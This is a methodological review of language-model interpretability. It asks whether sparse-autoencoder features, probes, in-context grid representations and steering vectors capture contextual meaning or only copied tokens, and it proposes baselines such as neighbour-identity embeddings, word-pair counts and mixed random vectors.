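Researchers often look for high-level features by comparing two sets of texts. A feature that is more active on step-by-step solutions than on ordinary web pages becomes a candidate "reasoning feature". But solutions also contain more words such as "wait", "let" and "therefore". Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, test whether those words are enough to activate the features:

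1. Record each feature's highest activation in 1,000 reasoning texts and 1,000 ordinary ones, each 64 tokens long.
2. Calculate Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by their pooled standard deviation, and keep the 100 features with the highest values.
3. For each feature, find the tokens and short phrases with the highest average activation in the reasoning texts.
4. Insert a few of them into ordinary texts. One method puts three tokens at the front, while others scatter them, replace existing words, or insert phrases or tokens with their usual preceding words.
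5. Calculate d again, this time between the altered and unaltered texts, and keep the largest effect from any method.

Ma and colleagues classify a feature with a statistically significant effect as token-driven if d is at least 0.8, partially token-driven if d is between 0.5 and 0.8, and weakly token-driven if d is between 0.2 and 0.5. They call all other features context-dependent.

The experiment covered 14 main combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. Between 45% and 90% of features were token-driven to some degree, and 23% to 66% met the strictest threshold. Results were weaker in the older Gemma-2 models, where 43% to 56% of features showed any effect and at most 8% showed a large one.

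The researchers also measured token concentration, the share of a feature's total activation that comes from its top 30 tokens. Between 30% and 78% of the top-ranked features had a concentration above 50%. The two measures can give conflicting results, as the next table shows.

| Model, layer and reasoning texts | Large effect | Any effect | High concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 17, mathematics | 58% | 90% | 32% |
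| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22, mathematics | 23% | 45% | 30% |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22, general questions | 33% | 56% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19, mathematics | 46% | 77% | 52% |

In the first row, most features respond to inserted tokens, but few have a high concentration. A feature can fire on hundreds of different words, with any one of them enough to activate it. Low concentration, like high entropy, is therefore weak evidence that a feature depends on context.

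In one closely examined combination, putting tokens at the front worked best for about 70% of features. This version of the test is especially convincing because the ordinary text comes after the tokens, so it can't have contributed to a feature firing on them.

The token-driven classification is broader than it sounds, though. If a feature is almost inactive on ordinary text, its values there hardly vary, so a small rise in activation can produce a large d. A feature could therefore count as token-driven even if its activation stays far below its level in real reasoning. Taking the best of several methods also raises the shares somewhat.

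Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect such features. Suppose a word such as "wait" in a reasoning text adds a cue of size 1 in one direction, and everything else about the reasoning adds a vector of about the same length spread evenly over 100 directions, or about 0.1 in each. If the SAE's sparsity penalty subtracts 0.2 from every value and sets anything smaller to 0, the SAE keeps the cue at 0.8 but only about 1% of the other vector's squared length. This simplified model doesn't describe how a real SAE trains.

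### Do any features respond to context?

The same study found that inserted words failed to activate between 10% and 55% of the features tested in the main combinations. Ma and colleagues put 248 of these features through a second test. They used Gemini 3 Pro to propose what each feature detects, then to write ordinary texts meant to activate it and paraphrases of reasoning texts meant not to activate it. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or to a formal academic style.

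A feature that responds to style can still depend on context, so this result is evidence against the label "reasoning" but not against context-dependence. The test is also very demanding, because the model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples and might have found them even for a feature that tracks reasoning fairly well. Ma and colleagues add that reasoning may be spread over many features, which a test of single features can't detect.

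Dooms and Wilhelm found another sign that some features respond to context. In layer 8 of GPT-2, a minority of features didn't respond to any of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and these features seemed to have more interesting meanings. Common short sequences can't explain them, though a rare word or phrase could still activate them.

The most direct evidence comes from SAEs that cover longer stretches of text. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) averages the hidden states of Qwen3.5-9B over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens and trains SAEs on the averages. One version reconstructs the chunk's own average, and another predicts the average of a neighbouring chunk. The paper compares them with ordinary SAEs trained on the same text.

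A language model judged 1,000 random features from each sparse autoencoder (SAE). A feature counted as high-level if it responded to a shared concept in at least six of its ten example texts and no simple surface rule explained the pattern. In the SAE that rebuilds its own chunk, 34.8% of features met this test, compared with 17.2% in an ordinary SAE. So even an ordinary SAE has a sizeable minority of features that look conceptual to a judge, though most features in both SAEs do not.

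Wang and colleagues then looked for features that detect backtracking, where a text abandons one plan for another. They rewrote passages to remove cue words such as "wait" while keeping the change of plan. The chunk-level feature still detected backtracking in 66% of the rewritten passages, while the features from two types of token-level SAE did so in under 5%. They also report that the chunk-level features mostly ignored passages that kept the cue words but had no backtracking. A feature that only detects "wait" would fail both tests.

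Their combined measure averages how often a feature detects reasoning when cue words are absent and how often it rejects passages that have the cues but no reasoning, across several kinds of reasoning. A third version of the chunk-level SAE, which rebuilds its own chunk and predicts the neighbouring one, scored 59% to 64% at three settings, against 46.6% and 25.9% for the token-level SAEs. This is only somewhat better than a feature that never fires, which would score 50% because it would reject every misleading passage and detect nothing.

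Averaging over a chunk also raises the same problem as the six sentences about cooking and sailing. In a test of finding two passages from the same document, the version that predicts neighbouring chunks scored 77.0%, against 64.1% for the best token-level SAE, even though the passages shared few words. The lexical baseline in that test counted only shared words, so it couldn't match "lava" with "eruption", but averaged embeddings could. The backtracking result is harder to explain this way, though a rewritten passage about a blocked route and a new attempt still contains words like "blocked", "return" and "another". Testing averaged input embeddings on the same passages would show how much of the 66% those words can account for.

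## Can copied tokens pass for contextual meaning?

Suppose a probe predicts the sense of "bank" from the hidden state at that word in "The river bank flooded". A baseline that sees only the embedding of "bank" can do no better than predict the more common sense, so any accuracy the probe gains over it counts as a contribution from context. But attention may only have copied "river" into the state at "bank", and the probe can learn that "river" goes with one sense and "loan" with the other. The state then depends on context because it holds two words instead of one, but the network may not have combined them into a meaning.

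Averaging the embeddings of the whole sentence would catch this case, since "river" is in the average, but it would miss copied information about word order, such as which word came immediately before.

### Reading a word's neighbours

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, measured this kind of copying in BERT. They trained a small neural-network probe to predict, from a single hidden state, which of 8,282 words was one, two or three places away. Its accuracy was 62% for the next word at layer 3 and 51% for the previous word at layer 2. The best results were 24% for words two places away and 15% for three. At layer 0, accuracy was between 6% and 12%, because some words are predictable from the word beside them.

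The copied information is more useful than these figures indicate. A probe that outputs "walked" when the neighbour is "walks" counts as wrong, though for many purposes the two words are equally informative.

Kunz and Kuhlmann propose a "context-only hypothesis", that a probe for grammar uses only the identities of nearby words. They argue that none of the usual baselines can reject it. Random word vectors and control tasks test only whether a probe can memorise individual words. Layer 0 contains no information about neighbours. Random layers do mix in some context, but trained layers may simply preserve the neighbours' identities more cleanly.

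The hypothesis might also explain why probes tend to find parts of speech in BERT's lower layers and sentence structure in its middle layers. Some researchers took this pattern to mean that BERT analyses language in the traditional order, though probes that relied only on neighbouring words might show it too. This is because the nearest words are easiest to recover from the lower layers, and more distant words from the middle layers. Kunz and Kuhlmann didn't test whether probes work this way, but earlier studies hadn't ruled it out.

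Klafka and Ettinger (2020), in *Spying on your neighbors*, used tightly controlled five-word sentences such as "The lawyer questioned the judge". They trained probes to predict a property of one word from the hidden state at another, such as predicting whether the subject is animate from the state at the verb. They chose the vocabulary so that GloVe vectors scored at chance on every word except the one that had the property. In GPT, the predecessor of GPT-2, probes could predict the subject's number, gender and animacy almost perfectly from every later word.

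Klafka and Ettinger also tested whether probes could pick out the subject itself from 30 candidates. Accuracy was far above chance but well below 100%, and they concluded that models pass on general features of a word more robustly than its identity. That conclusion compares a choice between two answers with a choice among thirty, which is harder whatever the state contains. The GloVe control shows that the information came from another word, but it doesn't show what form the information took. GloVe did well on the subject noun itself, so a copy of that noun's vector would be enough to explain the results. Even a copy too imprecise to distinguish "waitress" from "actress" would reveal the gender.

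### A grid of words inside Llama

The most discussed case is Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, short for in-context learning of representations. They wanted to know whether a model would give familiar words new meanings that exist only in its current text:

1. Place 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", on a 4 × 4 grid.
2. Take a random walk, moving at each step to a word directly above, below, left or right, and write down the words in order. A walk might begin "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera".
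3. Give the text to Llama-3.1-8B. For each word, average the hidden states at layer 26 (of 32) over its occurrences among the last 50 tokens.
4. Plot the 16 averages along their first two principal components.

With enough text, the averages form a recognisable grid, although the model has seen only a string of words. In a similar experiment, the researchers arranged words in a ring and wrote out random pairs of neighbours. "Apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6 but almost opposite each other by layer 26, matching their positions in the ring. When the researchers used the days of the week in a scrambled order, the usual order remained in the first two components and the scrambled order appeared in the next two.

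They measured the fit between the hidden states and the grid with the Dirichlet energy:

E = sum of ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² over all pairs of neighbouring words

Here hᵢ is the average state for word i. The energy is low when neighbours have similar states. It would also be zero if every word had the same state, so the researchers repeated the analysis with states rescaled to rule this out, and got similar but noisier results.

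Park and colleagues' other measure, rule-following accuracy, is the total probability that the model gives to valid next words. If the neighbours of "apple" are "bird" and "house", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, its accuracy is 0.9. The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. They concluded that the model reorganises its representations to match the grid and that this "allows the model to perform well".

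They did consider copying. Their baseline assumes that a model predicts perfectly from a word once it has seen that word, which has probability

p = 1 − ((n − 1)/n)ˡ

for n words and a text of l tokens. A second version requires two sightings. Neither curve matched Llama's accuracy, which rose slowly at first and then faster. But that excludes only a perfect copier, and one that becomes more reliable each time a pair recurs needn't follow either curve. On hexagonal grids, Llama generally scored below the copying baseline, which is hardly a sign that it was doing something more than copying.

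The researchers also changed the first two components of the current word's state to match those of another word. On the grid, the model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the change. They describe the components as having "some" causal role. But the components that give each word its place on the grid also help to distinguish the words, so the change may only have led the model to treat "apple" as "plane" when predicting the next word.

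### How a model copies pairs of words

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a mechanism that could solve this task without a map. Attention in each layer consists of several heads, which work in parallel. An induction circuit combines two kinds of head in different layers. Suppose the text contains "apple bird" and, much later, "apple" again:

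1. At "bird", a previous-token head looks back one place and copies information about "apple" into the hidden state.
2. At the second "apple", an induction head looks for earlier positions whose states contain "apple" as the preceding word. It finds "bird".
3. The induction head copies "bird" to the current position, which makes "bird" more likely as the next word.

If "house" has also followed "apple", the induction head can find both continuations, and the model can divide its probability between them. In a random walk, every word that has followed "apple" is one of its neighbours, so copying one of these words always produces a valid move. Olsson and colleagues had strong evidence that the induction circuit was important in small models without MLPs, but their evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

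### The grid as a by-product

Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, tested this explanation on Llama-3.1-8B by disabling two kinds of attention head. Previous-token heads attend to the token just before the current one, and induction heads attend to the token that followed the current token's first occurrence. To find them, Arditi gave the model 32 random tokens followed by the same 32 again and ranked all 1,024 heads on both patterns. Arditi then set the outputs of the top-ranked heads to zero while the model read walks on the grid.

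| Heads removed | Rule-following accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 |
| 32 random heads of other kinds | about 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 |

Removing 32 induction heads cut accuracy by more than half, but the grid still appeared in the plots. So the grid can be present even when the model predicts badly. Removing 32 previous-token heads lowered accuracy and also disrupted the grid.

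Arditi proposes that previous-token heads mix each word's state with that of the word before it, which in a random walk is always a neighbour. A word's state, averaged over many occurrences, is then the word itself plus an average of its neighbours. To test whether this mixing alone could produce a grid, Arditi gave each of the 16 words a random vector of 4,096 numbers and added the average of its neighbours' vectors. The principal components of the resulting vectors showed a clear grid. Llama's individual states also fit this explanation, since the state at "math" after "plane" tends to lie between the averages for the two words.

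According to the abstract on the conference's website, induction circuits can fully explain the model's performance, which is a stronger claim than these results support. Without its top 32 induction heads, Llama still scored about twice what random guessing would, and it kept improving with more text. Weaker copying heads may account for the remaining performance, but the experiment doesn't establish that.

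### Six words on a ring

A smaller version is easy to work through by hand. Put "lamp", "goat", "salt", "coin", "fern" and "drum" in a ring, so that "drum" is next to "lamp". Give each word a random vector of length 1. Random vectors with thousands of numbers are almost exactly at right angles, so every pair starts with a cosine similarity of about 0. Then add to each vector the average of its two neighbours:

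new lamp = lamp + ½ goat + ½ drum

new goat = goat + ½ lamp + ½ salt

Both new vectors contain "lamp" and "goat", one in amounts 1 and ½ and the other in amounts ½ and 1, so their dot product is (1 × ½) + (½ × 1) = 1. Each has a squared length of 1 + ¼ + ¼ = 1.5, so their cosine similarity is 1/1.5, or 0.67. "Lamp" and "salt" share only the ½ "goat" added to each, which gives ¼/1.5, or 0.17. "Lamp" and "coin" have no tokens in common, so their similarity is 0.

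| Similarity to "lamp" | goat | salt | coin | fern | drum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before mixing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After mixing | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.67 |

Similarity now falls with distance around the ring, and the Dirichlet energy has halved. The first two principal components explain 90% of the variance and place the six words at the corners of a regular hexagon, in the right order. A second round of mixing would raise their share of the variance to about 99%.

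Each mixing step used only a word and its two neighbours, and no step computed that the links close into a ring. The original vectors have no trace of a ring, so the whole ring would count as a contribution from context when measured against an embedding baseline. The ring does come from context, but copying adjacent words is enough to produce it.

The mixed vectors contain information about the ring, since a complete list of neighbours determines the ring. But the hexagon isn't evidence that anything has used that list to work out relations between words that never appeared together.

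Arditi's account doesn't easily explain why the grid becomes clear only after many tokens, since previous-token heads are active from the beginning of the text. Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025), in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, offer a possible answer. In their theory, each word's states settle towards a stable value as the text grows longer, and attention mixes neighbours' states in successive layers. This repeated mixing shrinks sharp differences between neighbours faster than gradual differences across the whole grid, so the grid comes to dominate, even over the words' ordinary meanings. The theory doesn't explain how the attention patterns arise, but the patterns it assumes account for more than 70% of the attention connections the researchers measured.

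They also tested Llama on walks in which 1% of steps jumped to a random word. With enough text, its predictions contained almost no invalid moves. Simply counting word pairs would give a similar result, because each valid pair recurs far more often than any particular error.

### Does the model use the grid?

The grid in Llama's hidden states can be useful to the model even if it is a by-product. In *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, Ransome (2026) removed three directions that held most of the grid, and accuracy fell from 89% to 70%. Removing three random directions made no difference. Removing the top 32 copying heads reduced accuracy to 28%, and removing the grid directions as well lowered it to 20%, close to the 19% expected from guessing.

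Ransome concludes that the copying heads contribute partly through the geometry. The experiment shows that the directions matter, but it is weaker evidence that their grid shape matters, because the same directions also help to distinguish the 16 words. An induction head has to recognise the current word before it can look for earlier occurrences.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues argue in *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) that copying is only half of the explanation. They alternated segments of walks on a grid with segments of walks on a ring, in one version using the same 16 words for both. They report that Llama's hidden states contained both shapes in perpendicular directions, whereas copying would have blended them. But principal components are always perpendicular, and the researchers leave it to later work to measure how well these directions match each graph. They also don't report mixing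 random vectors according to both graphs, which would show what a blend looks like. Their energy measure should fall as the geometry improves, but it rose from 0.785 with a short text to 0.828 with a long one.

They also found that Llama needed more text to learn the grid than the ring, which they interpret as a preference for simpler structures. A model that only copies tokens from earlier in the text could show the same difference, because the ring has 32 ordered pairs of neighbours and the grid has 48, so each ring pair recurs about one and a half times as often in texts of equal length.

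The interventions used pairs of prompts, one from each graph, that ended in the same word. Each intervention replaced the hidden state at the second prompt's final word with the one from the first prompt. This moved the predictions 60% of the way towards the first prompt's graph at layer 16 and 99% of the way at layer 30. The layer 30 result is unsurprising, because by then the hidden state almost determines the output.

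The replacement also favoured neighbours whose link to the final word had never occurred in the receiving prompt. Kowalyshyn and colleagues see this as evidence against simple copying, but the transplanted state came from a different walk of 1,400 tokens. If that walk was on the grid, each ordered pair of neighbours would have occurred about 29 times on average, so the donor run could have made the prediction by copying.

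Their steering result is harder to explain by copying. They added a single vector, the average difference between grid and ring states, to the final state of ring prompts. This recovered 45% of the difference between the two graphs, compared with 2% for a random vector of the same length. One vector can't list the neighbours of every word. It might still reflect word frequency if the words kept their places from walk to walk, since words in the middle of a grid come up more often than those in the corners. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and inference operate in parallel. That may be right, but copying alone could also explain most of their evidence.

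### Asking for something the text never showed

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) ask whether models can use the structure for anything else. They call a representation "inert" in a given task if it is readable but plays no causal part in the response. They tested three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B on grids and lines of words.

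In one experiment, the models either continued the walk directly or received it in a user's message and had to reply with the next word. They did well when continuing directly and poorly when replying, though the geometry was about equally good in both conditions. This is roughly what one would expect from induction circuits, because in a reply, formatting tokens separate the last word of the walk from the prediction. That word is then no longer the current token, so the simple copying rule doesn't apply.

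In the other experiment, a few examples came after the walk, each pairing a word with the one two steps below it. The model then had to give the word two steps below a new word. The two words in a pair are never adjacent in the walk, so the model can't answer by copying a word that came right after the new one.

The open models mostly did badly. Their best results on the 4 × 4 grid were around 40%, and they may have reached even that with little use of the grid. The grid has only eight such pairs, which together use each of the 16 words once. The six examples use 12 words and the question uses another, so a model that guesses among the remaining three would be right 33% of the time. Lepori and colleagues calculate that picking a random neighbour from the walk would also score 33% on the easier rule of moving one step down.

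The models did much better when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, with some scoring over 75%, so their difficulty was not just in learning the rule. Reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better than the open models on lines but still failed on grids. Those models are well behind current ones, so their failures are weak evidence of what today's models can do.

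These results show that being able to read a grid from a model doesn't guarantee that the model can use it. They don't show where the grid comes from, and a model that fails this task might still use the grid for another task.

In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) added up to 32 complete demonstrations before the question, each with its own walk, examples and answer. The words had different places in each demonstration, so copying an earlier answer wouldn't work. Accuracy rose in all nine models, from seven families.

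A probe could read the grid about equally well with or without demonstrations. But removing the directions the probe used hurt performance more, relative to removing random directions, when the model had seen demonstrations. This is the best evidence so far that models can make some use of the structure beyond predicting the next step. Matsutani and colleagues acknowledge that part of the improvement comes from shortcuts such as eliminating candidates, and that they didn't compare the grid directions with other task-relevant directions.

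### Baselines that include copying

A suitable baseline has to receive whatever attention could have copied. Three kinds fit the cases above.

| Baseline | What it contains | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour identity | Embeddings of the current word and nearby words, joined in order | Probes on ordinary sentences |
| Word-pair counts | How often each word has followed each other word in this text | Next-word predictions |
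| Mixed random vectors | A random vector per word plus the average of its neighbours' vectors | Maps, rings and other geometry |

The neighbour-identity baseline joins the embeddings of a word and its neighbours. These should include words on both sides for BERT, but only the current and earlier words for a GPT-style model. As with averaged embeddings, a linear probe can only add up word scores, but each score now depends on the word's position. The probe can therefore use "river" to identify the sense of "bank" in "river bank". But it can't classify "very good" and "not bad" as positive and "very bad" and "not good" as negative, because the two pairs contain the same four words in the same positions and so must have equal total scores. If a linear probe on hidden states classifies all four phrases correctly, those states must combine the words in a way that copying alone can't. For other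 properties, hidden states could also score higher than the baseline because they carry information from words outside the chosen window, so researchers should check whether a wider window removes the difference.

A word-pair baseline predicts each next word in proportion to how often it has followed the current word. On Park and colleagues' walks, all of its predictions are valid once the current word has appeared before. Llama's accuracy levelled off at about 0.90, so accuracy on this task can't show that the model does more than copy. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) repeats the task with other models and marks the point at which copying an earlier successor becomes possible. A model that had inferred the grid could predict a link before seeing it, so these marks aren't upper limits. Leaving a few links out of the walk would test this directly,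 because the pair counts for those links would stay at zero however long the text is.

For the mixed baseline, the researcher averages random vectors and computes the components and energy of the averages as for the hidden states. Matsutani and colleagues compared their probe with unmixed random vectors, which gave an AUC of about 0.5 for telling neighbours from other pairs. That shows the probe wasn't inventing the grid, but copying would easily score higher than 0.5. In the six-word ring, mixing raises the AUC from 0.5 to 1 because it puts every pair of neighbours closer together than any other pair.

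## Which tests separate meaning from repeated tokens?

Baselines estimate how much of a score the tokens can explain. Researchers can also choose texts so that the tokens explain as little as possible, either by using the same words to mean different things or by rewording a text without changing its meaning. With both methods, the tokens can still affect the score, because words carry associations and attention can copy words from one position to another.

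### The same word in two senses

Each item in a word-in-context test is a pair of sentences that share a target word, and the task is to decide whether the word has the same sense in both. The target's input embedding is the same in both sentences, so it can't reveal the answer, but the identities of neighbouring words such as "river" and "loan" still can if the model copies them into the target's representation.

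*RSD* (2026) compares GPT-2's hidden states for "bank", "bat" and "seal" with the model's preferred continuations. For "bank", the two had a correlation on held-out prompts of 0.998 at layer 1 and 0.977 at layer 10. A correlation that high at layer 1 may require little more than copying the neighbouring words. The paper claims only that such a match can exist in small, designed settings.

*Everyone Was Right* has a stricter design, in which the same words appear under both labels. It compares words such as "walk" as nouns and as verbs, and splits the average hidden state of word i in class c into four parts:

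M(i, c) = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i, c)

Here μ is the overall average, α is the effect of the word, β is the effect of the class, and γ is the remainder specific to this word in this class. At layer 0, "walk" has the same vector as a noun and as a verb, so β and γ are both zero, and any nonzero value in later layers must come from context. If attention only copied the preceding "the" into every noun and the preceding "to" into every verb, β would change but γ would not, because every word in a class would receive the same copy.

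The study found γ in all six language models it tested, and γ held information about the class that β did not. This result passes a strong lexical control, but it concerns grammatical class, not meaning in full. It also doesn't show that the models learned anything special about "walk" as a verb. In an artificial language where the effects of word and class were additive, small nonlinear networks still produced a detectable, though usually tiny, γ in 45% of runs, against the 5% expected by chance.

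### Swapping roles

A baseline that ignores word order can't tell "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog", but a probe could still learn that the man gets bitten whenever "dog" comes first. Adding passive sentences such as "the dog was bitten by the man" removes that shortcut.

| Sentence | Does the man get bitten? |
|---|---|
| The dog bit the man | Yes |
| The man bit the dog | No |
| The man was bitten by the dog | Yes |
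| The dog was bitten by the man | No |

As with "very good" and "not bad", the two "yes" sentences together have the same nouns and verb forms in the same positions as the two "no" sentences. A linear probe on the embeddings, concatenated in order, therefore has an AUC of exactly 0.5. A linear probe on hidden states can succeed only if the network has combined the words. An MLP probe could combine them itself, so its success would be weaker evidence that the network had done so.

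*Before the Choice* (2026) uses role swaps to study how models represent options they didn't take. In one invented world, one state leads towards a reward and another leads to a dead end. The paired world swaps these roles but keeps the states' names and the model's chosen action the same. A probe that always favours one name gets only one of the two worlds right.

The hidden states at the names can leak the answer because they may already reflect where each path leads. A related test in the same paper studied the hidden state at the moment of decision. A control without that state scored as high as 1.00 using only the chosen action and the states at the names.

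### Changing one number

Sofroniew and colleagues kept the wording of a prompt nearly constant and changed one quantity. In their best-known example, a user who feels great after taking some amount of Tylenol, a painkiller, asks for help getting more. The user sounds equally cheerful at safe and dangerous doses, so a model has to use the number to detect the danger.

Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, describes a test that used six templates. For each template, the researchers compared the hidden state at the last token with the vectors for "afraid", "happy", "sad" and "calm". In Claude, similarity to the "afraid" vector rose with the dose of Tylenol and with the number of hours someone had gone without food. The effects were small in absolute terms, with cosine similarities between roughly −0.08 and 0.08.

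Hong repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B, and 19 of the 24 trends went in the expected direction. If each direction were a coin toss, 19 or more would match only about 0.3% of the time. But the four emotions share the same prompts, and "happy" and "sad" tend to move in opposite directions, so there are fewer than 24 independent results. Hong also counts 20 trends as strong, so at least one strong trend went the wrong way. The reported similarities for Llama run from −1.5 to 2.0. Cosines can't exceed 1, so these are probably projections that Hong didn't divide by the length of the hidden state.

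Since only the number changes, the rest of the wording can't explain a trend by itself. The number still can, if larger numbers happen to lie closer to "afraid" in any sentence. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, tested for this with a matching prompt about walking. Both the milligrams of Tylenol and the steps walked ran from 1,000 to 9,000. If s is a total made by adding a fixed score for each word, then

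[s(Tylenol, 9,000) − s(Tylenol, 1,000)] − [s(steps, 9,000) − s(steps, 1,000)] = 0

The number's contribution is the same in both prompts, so it cancels. The result can differ from zero only if the number and its setting combine.

In three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, the two vectors plotted by Scherbakov and colleagues rose with the amount of Tylenol, ibuprofen or cough syrup and stayed nearly flat for steps. But the researchers had picked these two from 1,036 candidates for having the largest average rise for the drugs minus the rise for steps, and plotted them beside only one random direction. It would be fairer to compare them with the best two of 1,036 random directions, or to choose the vectors using one drug and test them on another. Hong's test avoids this problem because Hong fixed the four emotions in advance.

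Even a clean result could come from a stored association between "9,000 mg" and overdoses. A test could rule this out by using prompts about an invented drug, with a stated safe limit of 20 mg in one version and 20,000 mg in the other. A dose of 9,000 mg would be dangerous only in the first version.

### The same meaning in different words

In a type-disjoint split, no word appears in both the training and the test data, but stored associations can still leak. Datta and colleagues use this kind of split in their letter-counting study. Holding out whole continents applies the same idea to places. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) instead uses a control task with random labels to check for memorisation, and a probe at layer 0 to check for stored associations.

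Invented words make a stricter test because they have few associations. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) trained probes for sentence structure on ordinary text, then tested them on grammatical nonsense in the style of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". The probes did worse in every setting, one by about 15 points on average, though most still beat their baselines. So the probes had partly relied on what the words meant. Endings such as "-ed" still gave clues to the structure, and some of the drop may have come from the models' trouble with invented words.

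Paraphrases and translations keep the meaning and change the words. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, studied DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters. They translated short English sentences into six languages and averaged the hidden states of each sentence's translations. If X is the hidden state of the English sentence and T is this average, they removed the shared part with

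X − (X · T / |T|²) T

They did the same with an average over other sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech. The table shows the best result from any layer on two tests: identifying a sentence's sequence of parts of speech, and finding its English paraphrase among the three most similar candidates.

| Average removed | Sequence identified | Paraphrase found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 85% |
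| Translations of the sentence | 85% | 66% |
| Translations of another sentence | 85% | 83% |
| Sentences with the same structure | 10% | 90% |
| Sentences with another structure | 81% | 85% |

The translations contain no English, and the Chinese and Arabic ones can share few tokens with the original, so the drop from 85% to 66% is good evidence that the hidden states contain information about content that doesn't depend on English words. Most paraphrases were still easy to find afterwards, so the average captures only part of what makes them similar.

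Acevedo and colleagues also found that paraphrases looked dissimilar in the early layers and similar in the middle ones, and they suggest that the network builds the meaning in between. But they used only the last three tokens of each sentence. In one example, they paired "We must carefully observe the rules" with "The rules must be followed with care". The sentences share "the", "rules" and "must", but their last three words don't overlap. Similarity could therefore rise with depth partly because attention copies earlier words into the final positions. Averaging the input embeddings across each whole sentence would show how similar the paraphrases were before the first layer.

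Translations can share tokens too. In *False Friends Are Not Foes*, Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) trained small models on English and one other language while controlling which tokens the two languages shared. In one condition, the languages shared only tokens whose meanings differed, such as "pie", which means "foot" in Spanish. Tokens with similar meanings had separate embeddings in each language. When English was paired with Turkish, Chinese, Arabic or Swahili, the hidden states of the shared tokens were more alike across languages than those of the tokens with similar meanings. There was no significant difference when English was paired with Spanish or German.

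A shared token can make a model's representations of two languages look aligned even where the meanings differ. When the languages shared no tokens, words with similar meanings still had somewhat more similar representations than words with different meanings, so context can produce some alignment without shared tokens. A translation test should leave out shared tokens, including names and numerals.

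Scherbakov and colleagues built their concept vectors from stories in four languages and tested them on a fifth. The median AUC was between 0.997 and 0.999, which a word list from a single language can't explain. Input embeddings might explain it if they already place translations near each other, so this test also needs an embedding baseline.

### Changing a direction and watching the behaviour

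To find out whether a model uses what a probe can read, researchers change the hidden state and observe what the model does. They can add a direction, remove one, or replace part of the state with its value from another prompt, which is called patching. Datta and colleagues measure the effect of a patch as

share restored = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is the model's preference for the answer that is correct for the "clean" prompt. The corrupted run uses an altered prompt, and the patched run uses the same altered prompt but replaces one state with the corresponding state from the clean run. A share of 1 means the patch fully restored the preference, and 0 means it had no effect.

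In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties from BERT's hidden states. To remove each one, they trained a linear probe to predict it, deleted the directions the probe used, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common label. Then they checked how well BERT could still predict a masked word.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Words right before removal | After removing random directions | After removing the property |
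|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 84.4% | 57.0% | 54.6% | 33.3% |
| Named entity type | 90.7% | 57.7% | 56.9% | 48.4% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.5% | 57.7% | 57.5% | 56.9% |

Probes could identify the start of a phrase about as well as the part of speech, but removing the phrase-start information barely affected BERT's predictions. A high probe score is therefore a poor guide to whether a model uses a property. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) found a similar gap using arithmetic prompts that differed in one detail. The study could read an intermediate value from one model with a score of 0.96, but its main patching test classified the value as unused.

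A causal effect doesn't show that a direction is more than lexical, because words have causes and effects inside the model too. Ignoring some rescaling, a language model scores each possible next token t by multiplying the final hidden state h by an output vector uₜ. Adding a direction d with strength k changes the score to

uₜ · (h + kd) = uₜ · h + k(uₜ · d)

If d is the average output vector of words such as "fire", "blood" and "ambulance", adding it makes those words more likely, so the text becomes more alarming and the intervention appears to succeed. Likewise, the part-of-speech directions that Elazar and colleagues removed may only separate nouns from verbs in BERT's output vocabulary.

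Emotion vectors promote related words. In Hong's replication, 57 of the 171 emotion vectors had the emotion's name among the 20 tokens they promoted most. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) found that vectors made from stories tend to promote emotion words, such as "angrily" for anger. One anger vector made from images instead promoted words for a suit and for family members.

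Adding a direction at an earlier layer can also have the same effect as putting related words in the prompt, and later layers may respond with complex behaviour. A useful control is to steer with a direction made from the hidden states of single words such as "fire", each run through the model alone. If this works just as well, the effect is not evidence that the original direction is more than lexical.

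### An embedding baseline as a formal test

Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, made the comparison with input embeddings their main hypothesis test. OpenVLA is a model with 7 billion parameters that turns camera images and written instructions into movements of a robot arm. If e(t) is the average input embedding of the image patches at step t, their probes predicted how it would change:

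Δe = e(t + K) − e(t)

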